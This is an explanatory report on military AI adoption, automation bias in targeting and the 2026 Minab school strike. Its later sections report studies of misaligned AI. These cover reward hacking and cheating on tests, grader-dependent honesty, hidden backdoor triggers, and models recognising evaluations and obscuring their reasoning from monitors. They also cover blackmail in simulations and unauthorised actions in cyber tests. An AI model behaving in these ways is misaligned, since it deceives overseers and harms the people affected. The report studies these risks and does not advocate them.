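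These articles predate DeepSeek, but similar worries appear in later work. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 articles from PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, and found warnings about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles and public statements and concluded that many PLA decision-makers now expect major difficulties in integrating AI across the force. American officials have also complained about unfinished data systems, so an obstacle in China does not necessarily mean that the United States is ahead.

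The newest complaint is about false data. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched PLA Daily from January 2018 to June 2026 and found the Chinese term for data fabrication six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. By then Xi Jinping had removed five of the six officers he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and new disciplinary rules included a warning to units against "fabricated training results". Lim argues that frightened officers will overstate their readiness and that AI planning tools will learn from their reports. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, would be affected much less. The argument is plausible, but the newspaper evidence doesn't prove it, because none of the articles connects the purges to the quality of the data that military AI uses.

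### The gap in models

The most precise figures on who is behind are about AI models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, while the maker of a closed model keeps control of it. Raschka measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and finding the first day a public closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

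The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. Epoch AI puts the average gap on its general index at four months since January 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. The leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between closed models released in March (157) and April (162). The newest closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

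These figures compare the dates on which models became available, so they don't measure adoption lag. A force still has to approve a model, connect it to its data and train people to use it. Suppose one force gets a closed model on day 0 and needs 300 days to put it into regular use. A rival gets an equally good open-weight model on day 93 and needs 150 days. The rival has its model in regular use on day 243, so it is 57 days ahead in adoption despite being 93 days behind in models. ChatGPT's late arrival on GenAI.mil alone accounted for about eight weeks of delay, more than half of Kimi's 93 days.

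Open weights are also available outside the country that developed them, so a Chinese brigade, a Ukrainian start-up and a European defence ministry could all have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out. The comparison covers only public models. AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a military may have its own versions that no outsider has tested.

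### The missile gap

When nobody can see the answer, people's estimates tend to follow their interests and fears. Armed services want budgets, companies want contracts, and an intelligence analyst who misses a threat usually suffers more than one who exaggerates it. Admitting weakness can also help win funding. One of the Chinese authors Bresnick cites, who was vice chairman of a sensor industry association, wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones and recommended that the state fund companies developing sensor technology.

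The United States made the best-known error of this kind between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and used the same rocket to launch Sputnik that October. American analysts knew that the missile worked but could not tell how many there were. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The analysts therefore based their estimates on how many missiles Soviet industry could build if it tried.

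| Date of US intelligence estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Period it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes | Mid-1958 to mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100, rising to 500 | 1960, then 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

In September 1961 the Soviet Union had four operational ICBM launchers, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, plus some test pads. The United States had several dozen, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

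US analysts correctly judged how many missiles Soviet factories could build, but wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders had decided to build that many. The R-7 was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a launch site that was easy to spot, so the Soviet Union built very few and waited for a better missile. Rivals might similarly overestimate a force that skips a generation of AI models today. The US Air Force, which would operate most of America's own ICBMs, consistently gave the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed but did not want to reveal what the U-2 spy plane had photographed. Film from the first Corona spy satellites finally brought the estimates down, but by then Washington had already sped up its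 own missile programs.

American intelligence had made the opposite mistake with the Soviet atomic bomb. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. It repeated that estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb based on a stolen American design. In the mid-1960s, after the missile gap had been discredited, the United States underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have, and by about 1970 the Soviet force was larger than the American one. So a government cannot correct for bias simply by assuming that every warning is exaggerated.

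In military AI, the United States and China each treat the other's activity as a reason to hurry. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA's short contract deadlines should encourage the Pentagon to reform its own purchasing. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that PLA Daily cited American and Israeli use of AI against Iran when it urged Chinese forces to speed up.

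### Making the claim testable

The missile estimates included a number and a year, so satellite images could prove them wrong. The claim that "China is ahead in military AI" is harder to test because it includes neither. A testable version would be, for example, that by the end of 2027 a third of Chinese army brigades will use AI targeting tools in routine exercises, compared with a quarter of American ones. The evidence that is useful depends on what "behind" means.

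| Measure | Evidence about one's own force | Evidence about a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Scores on realistic military tasks | Scores of its public models on the same tasks |
| Best permitted model | Days from public release to approval on each network | Models named in contracts and delivery notices |
| Regular use | Share of units that have completed an exercise with the system | Repeat orders, bulk deliveries, training courses |
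| Combat performance | Hit rate under jamming, time from detection to strike, errors per 100 targets | Captured equipment, strike footage, results against similar defences |

For China, repeat orders are probably the best public indicator of adoption. Many of the projects the PLA requested in 2023 and 2024 had deadlines of three to six months, so most of those that went ahead should have finished by the end of 2025. If they worked, the PLA should since have ordered larger quantities of the same products and started courses to train people on them. Such orders would be good evidence of adoption, but their absence would be weaker evidence of failure, because the PLA might classify a project once it succeeds.

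## How errors get past human review in military systems

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, promised in March 2026 that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. That rule prevents a mistake only if the person deciding can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. That person often has little time and sees only evidence that the system has selected.

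### From an old record to a strike

The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each location has a number and an agency that must keep its entry current. Before a strike, someone nominates the target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. A decision-support system speeds up the early steps. In an example from IAPS, it combines satellite images, intercepted messages and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm.

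Suppose a barracks became a clinic five years ago and nobody updated its database entry. The software matches the "barracks" entry with recent military radio traffic from the base next door and puts the building on the target list with 95% confidence. The score reflects how well the evidence fits the entry, so it can be high even when the entry is wrong. The estimate of civilian deaths is low because it is calculated as if soldiers lived there.

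An error can get past three reviewers, even if they all follow their procedures, when none of them looks at a recent picture of the building. The analyst has two minutes and sees a familiar kind of target with a high score. The lawyer considers whether it is lawful to bomb a barracks, which it usually is. The commander sees that the analyst and the lawyer have already agreed.

IAPS warns that people are more likely to accept a recommendation that matches what they already expect. It also expects that staff who routinely defer to software will lose the skill of making assessments themselves, which would make later errors harder to catch.

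### How time pressure multiplies errors

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, four wrong targets remain. If time pressure halves the catch rate to 40%, 12 remain. Halving the catch rate triples the number of wrong strikes, because the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 60%. In general:

wrong strikes = targets × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

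The same rates, applied to the roughly 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, would leave 52 wrong targets if reviewers were careful and 156 if they were hurried. The rates are illustrative because the Pentagon has not published the real ones.

| | Error rate | Catch rate | Wrong strikes per 1,000 targets | Wrong strikes per 13,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 2% | 80% | 4 | 52 |
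| Hurried reviewers | 2% | 40% | 12 | 156 |
| Better software, relaxed reviewers | 0.5% | 20% | 4 | 52 |

The last row of the table shows how reviewers' trust in software can cancel an improvement in its accuracy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a new model cuts the error rate to a quarter, but reviewers come to trust it so much that they catch only 20% of its errors, as many wrong targets get through as before.

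Adding reviewers helps only if they use different evidence. If four wrong strikes per 1,000 get past the first reviewer, a second who independently caught 80% of them would reduce that to fewer than one. But if the second reviewer read the same out-of-date entry as the first, they might catch none.

Reviewers also sometimes reject good targets. If they wrongly rejected 5% of the 980 correct recommendations, the force would lose 49 targets. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 were more worried about reviewers approving bad targets. They warned that human approval may not guarantee control when AI leaves people less time to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

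### Experiments on automation bias

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

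After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right and whether they told participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

People's reliance on the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a force that gives AI to all its staff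 with only brief training may make many of them less careful.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how often people would approve a wrong target, because changing an answer is a good decision when the advice is right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The results at the top of the scale are also uncertain, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

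Participants were less than two percentage points more likely to change their answer when they thought the AI had been extensively tested, a surprisingly small difference. A force that fields a model early and labels it "still in testing" should therefore not expect the label to make users much more cautious about the model's advice.

Future officers did better on the same test, which Kahn and colleagues gave in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser had finished testing, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when it had and only 4.6% when it had not. In the easier rounds, where participants could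 check the aircraft against a guide, the civilians switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

Training may explain this, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also had less need of advice, because they got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the civilians. And they were taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, so the results may not hold for someone ten hours into a night shift in wartime. An experiment with serving targeting staff, using their own software and realistic time limits, would be much more informative.

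People can also make fatal errors by trusting a computer too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training officers only to doubt computers would make this kind of error more likely.

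### The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track and engage targets with little human help. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but one tenth has no exact binary form, so it stored a slightly smaller number. Each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. After roughly 100 hours of continuous operation, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

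The Patriot crew had no recommendation to review, because the system never showed them a target. Engineers had expected the batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. A test that kept one running for several days would probably have revealed the fault.

Israeli users noticed the problem two weeks before the attack. The US Army finished corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack. In the meantime the Army warned crews about "very long" running times without telling them how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. The deaths at Dhahran therefore support both sides of the argument about speed, because inadequate testing allowed the fault into service and slow delivery of the update kept it there.

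In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friends from enemies. Crews also habitually relied on the automated settings.

In the Tornado's case, the software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal did not register, and the battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. British investigators concluded that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Testers could have looked for this fault by flying friendly jets towards a battery on similar paths with their identification equipment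 switched off. Training that included false alarms would have given crews practice in questioning the computer.

### Unfamiliar conditions and enemy deception

Image-recognition software can fail when the weather, terrain or enemy equipment differs from the examples it learned from. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer models are probably more accurate, and most misidentified objects never become targets, so these figures do not measure how many strikes go wrong. But a commander who knew only the overall figure would have expected Maven to be about twice as accurate in fog as it was.

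An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged. Camouflage and decoys mostly waste the attacker's time and ammunition, but IAPS describes more dangerous methods. An adversary could corrupt a model's training data or feed the model false sensor readings during an operation. It could also plant a hidden trigger so that a model behaves normally in tests but, for example, targets friendly forces in battle. Researchers have produced such failures in experiments, and some hidden triggers survived standard safety measures.

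Ordinary testing is a poor defence against this kind of attack. Suppose a trigger is a paint pattern that appears on one vehicle in 10,000. A test with 1,000 random images would have about a 90% chance of not including it, but an enemy who knew the pattern could paint it on every vehicle in a brigade. Testers therefore need to measure average accuracy and also search deliberately for failures, as an enemy would.

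### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least one missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Officials confirmed to the Washington Post that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry indicated American forces were responsible. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," according to the Associated Press (2026).

Members of Congress demanded in July that the Pentagon release its findings on the school strike in Minab, Iran, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not done so in late November, as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By contrast, it accepted responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul less than a month after the attack. Most of what outsiders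 know about the causes of the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials and from journalists who studied satellite images.

Sources differ on the death toll. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to the Associated Press, or at least 175, according to the Washington Post. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. The blast left many bodies unrecognisable, and the Iranian government kept most foreign journalists out of the country.

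The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth. American targeting data apparently still listed the building as a military site.

An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it with a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who prepared the target did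 not know it was a school.

Three sources told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, better-connected databases alone might not have prevented the Minab strike. US doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, that checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. In mid-July, military leaders had not yet ordered a standard intelligence review that could help explain what happened, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

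Accounts conflict over AI's role in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* held people responsible. Semafor adds that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was known and fixed. In a legal analysis, *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo (2026) also considers AI unlikely to have been the main cause. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested and ranked targets during planning for the war, but a former senior defence official told the newspaper that the site was probably already on a list.

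The strongest evidence that AI contributed came in September, when Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They listed over-reliance on Maven as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its headline goes further than those findings. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

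These accounts can be reconciled. People had failed to correct the building's entry for years, so AI probably did not create the original error. But Maven may have made staff less likely to find the error by shortening the time for review and giving them the impression that software was checking the data.

The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, long before it used AI for targeting. During the Kosovo war, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three people. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread too thin. The deaths in Minab are therefore better evidence about the dangers of weak checks than about the dangers of using AI.

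### Whether better AI could have caught the error

Signs that the building was a school were easy to find. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Bo writes that systems like Maven can already flag old data and prompt further checks if planners set them up that way. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people missed.

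Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. He also warned that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up existing errors. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks checking the results of a strike afterwards is more important than having a human rather than a machine make the decision, because without those checks a force can't tell whether its tools are helping.

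The earlier example, in which hurried reviewers let 12 of 20 wrong targets through, gives a rough idea of what an automated check could achieve. Suppose software flags 15 of the 20, along with 49 good targets, so that reviewers can concentrate on 64 cases instead of 1,000. If they catch 12 of the 15 flagged errors and two of the five the software missed, six wrong targets remain. If they assume every unflagged target is correct and stop checking those, eight remain, which is still fewer than 12. But if commanders ignore the flags as well, all 20 go through.

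Both human failures may have occurred before the Minab strike, since some staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag problems and senior officials reportedly ignored warnings from people. An automated check would therefore work best if a flag removed a target from the list until someone had cleared that target.

Checking fixed targets would cause only a short delay. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare a building with recent images and maps, 64 flagged targets would take about 21 hours, or one day for three analysts. Checking all 1,000 would take 333 hours, or one day for 42 analysts. A mobile missile launcher might escape during the check, but the school in Minab had been in the same place for years, and planners could have checked it before the war began.

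## How misaligned models could fail in defence use

An up-to-date database might have kept the school in Minab off the target list. But better data would not fix a misaligned model, which can process every record correctly and still select bad targets because it learned the wrong objective in training.

CNAS argues in *Off Target* that misalignment, unlike ordinary unreliability, can do more harm as a model improves. Suppose a model that ranks targets has learned to look for gatherings of vehicles instead of military units. If it finds 30% of such gatherings, it will recommend some markets and weddings as well as enemy units. An improved version that finds 90% will recommend three times as many markets and weddings.

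Tests will miss this fault if every gathering of vehicles in the test images is military. Inspecting the software won't reveal it either. Engineers can trace the rules in conventional software, and anyone who did the arithmetic could have found the Patriot battery's clock error in its code. A neural network instead contains as many as trillions of numbers set by training, and nobody can reliably predict from them how a large network will behave in a new situation.

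Errors from misalignment are also more likely to compound, according to CNAS. For example, a model might estimate how much fuel 100 similar bases need. If it is merely unreliable, with independent errors of about 10% at each base, most of the errors cancel out and the total is typically off by about 1%. But if it has learned to minimise leftover fuel and therefore underestimates every base's needs by 10%, the total is 10% short. CNAS adds that a misaligned system is more likely to resist correction. If officers add a safety margin, this model might lower its next estimates to offset it.

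### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Since late 2024, a growing share of progress in frontier models has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns the reward without doing what the developers wanted. In one experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and gave it feedback on how well it grasped an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

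If busy officers graded an intelligence model's reports, they would reward the ones that look rigorous. The model could then learn to make its reports look rigorous rather than get them right, since that is often easier.

Cheating rates vary by model and task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from zero, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On the hardest tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, at least one in six successes involved cheating, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). At that rate, a model that appeared to complete 60% of the tasks would have completed at most 50% honestly. A military that bought the model based on its score would overestimate what the model could do.

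Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when developers reward exactly the right thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to avoid obstacles and reach a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had always earned the same reward as getting the coin.

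Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but Langosco and colleagues knew which two objectives to separate. The developers of a military model might not know that it had learned to look for gatherings of vehicles, so they might not think to include gatherings of civilian vehicles in its training images.

More varied training may also fail if the model has learned to aim for high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. That habit is useful in every kind of training, so variety does not discourage it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

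The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
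|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Released models also receive safety training, so the experiment does not show how often they behave this way. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks. But the finding matters for defence because such a model may stop behaving well once nobody is grading it, for example after a drone loses contact with its operator.

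### Why defence may be a harder setting

CNAS expects misalignment to be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. War often produces conditions that were absent from a model's training, and an enemy will create them deliberately. For example, an opponent who noticed the video game agent's habit would move the coin to make the agent fail.

AI companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces also need some behaviour that this training discourages. A military model may have to withhold information from an officer without the right clearance, write false radio messages to mislead an enemy, and help plan the use of force. The same model must never hide a fault from an inspector or write a false report to its own commander. Training it to be honest everywhere would make it useless for some tasks, but training it to deceive could lead it to deceive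 in tasks where deception is forbidden.

AI companies have started to write specifications that rank the sources of a model's instructions and limit what it may do. These could help, but CNAS considers alignment meaningfully harder when the right behaviour depends on context and authorisation. A misaligned model might, for example, send secret material to outsiders because it has wrongly concluded that an operation is illegal, or store passwords so that it still has access later.

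Some failures could be impossible to reverse. CNAS is most concerned about models with strong cyber skills, which might copy themselves to computers their operators do not control, and models that help build their successors, which could pass on their own faults. Both concerns will grow if armed forces use more agents. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that they will over the next few years, in work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

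The argument that misalignment is a harder problem in defence rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research into whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. It also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators, which are common in training data, may contribute to such misbehaviour, but nobody has shown that they affect the models armed forces use.

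### The evidence in late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. A misaligned targeting tool could cause many wrong strikes without coming near the catastrophic harm Anthropic was rating, so even a correct rating would be of little use in judging that kind of military risk.

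In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, it will rise as models improve unless alignment or safeguards improve too.

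METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Armed forces want agents with this ability, but it also makes an agent dangerous if the agent ignores the limits of its task.

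The tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra, but they may become less reliable as models get better at recognising them. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4 showed signs of suspecting a test less than 10% of the time, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so more than 80% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often.

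Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 1% of all tests. A newer model that recognises 95% will misbehave in 0.25%, so it will look four times safer even if it behaves no better in real use. To have a 95% chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once, testers would need about 1,200 trials with the newer model, compared with about 300 for the older one.

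Reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, can reveal misbehaviour that the answer hides, but this method is becoming less dependable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than an earlier OpenAI model to respect safety restrictions, but that its chain of thought was harder to monitor. OpenAI accepts in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Military buyers could add to the monitoring problem if they rejected any model whose written reasoning contained a bad intention, because developers might then train models to omit such intentions from their reasoning without removing them from the model.

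### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics point out that many of the worst results come from contrived scenarios. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and that the model was about to be replaced. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. The researchers acknowledged that a real model would be unlikely to meet so many cues to misbehave at once. A 2026 update by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues added four more kinds of failure, including covert changes to code and help with fraud, also in simulations.

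Misbehaviour in real use has been milder. According to CNAS, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes knowingly made up facts and citations in conversations typical of ordinary use. This would be a serious fault in an intelligence report, but it is much less serious than blackmail. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had taken unauthorised actions affecting outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity. The search found four such incidents, all already known, and nothing else as serious.

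Four in 481 million understates how often the models misbehave when they have the chance, because most of the records came from settings where they had no access to outside systems. The rate was much higher in a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (about 21%). Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were switched off for the test, and AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

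In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people affected were part of a simulation. This could be a defence of its actions, but the model's justifications for it were invalid. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Armed forces train constantly in simulations, so a military model that too readily treats real people as simulated would be especially dangerous.

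In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the models. He is right that monitoring could have limited the consequences, but if a model needs constant monitoring to stay within its orders, a force cannot safely use it where communications fail.

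The best evidence for optimism is that some newer models behave better than their predecessors. AISI tested whether models acting as research agents would continue an act of sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3% of the time, but Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution because models increasingly recognise tests. According to XenoSpectrum (2026), Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the security test. The newer models may have been better trained or more aware of the test, and only better training would make them safer in war.

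### Whether trust will limit adoption

CNAS predicts that trust will replace capability as the main limit on the use of AI in national security. Until recently, models were not good enough to plan operations or run cyber campaigns alone, so there was little reason to give them much authority. As models improve, militaries gain more by connecting them to secret data, command systems and the open internet. Each connection requires more confidence that the model will do what its operators intend.

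OpenAI's experience supports the prediction. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour rather than a lack of ability. During the summer, OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. Models must now pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI uses them internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) linked the slowdown to cyber concerns, so alignment was only part of the reason. The delays were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

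The Pentagon's experience supports the prediction less well. The obstacles that Steckler and others describe are mostly a lack of data, training and doctrine. The US military also used Claude for targeting before anyone had solved these alignment problems. Misalignment limits adoption only if a force refuses to use models it has reason to doubt. Automation bias can lead staff to trust a model more than they should, and adoption may then continue until a serious accident.

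A force could test CNAS's prediction by recording its reason each time it rejects, delays or restricts a use of AI. If CNAS is right, a growing share of those decisions should be due to doubts about models' behaviour rather than poor performance.

Whether alignment work speeds up adoption depends on what else a force is waiting for. Suppose a force fields a system only when the model is capable enough, the force's own data and staff are ready, and it has enough evidence that the model is aligned. It then fields the system when the last of these three conditions is met. The months in this table are illustrative.

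| Use | Model capable | Data and staff ready | Alignment evidence ready | In use | Time saved if the evidence comes six months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 3 | Month 12 | None |
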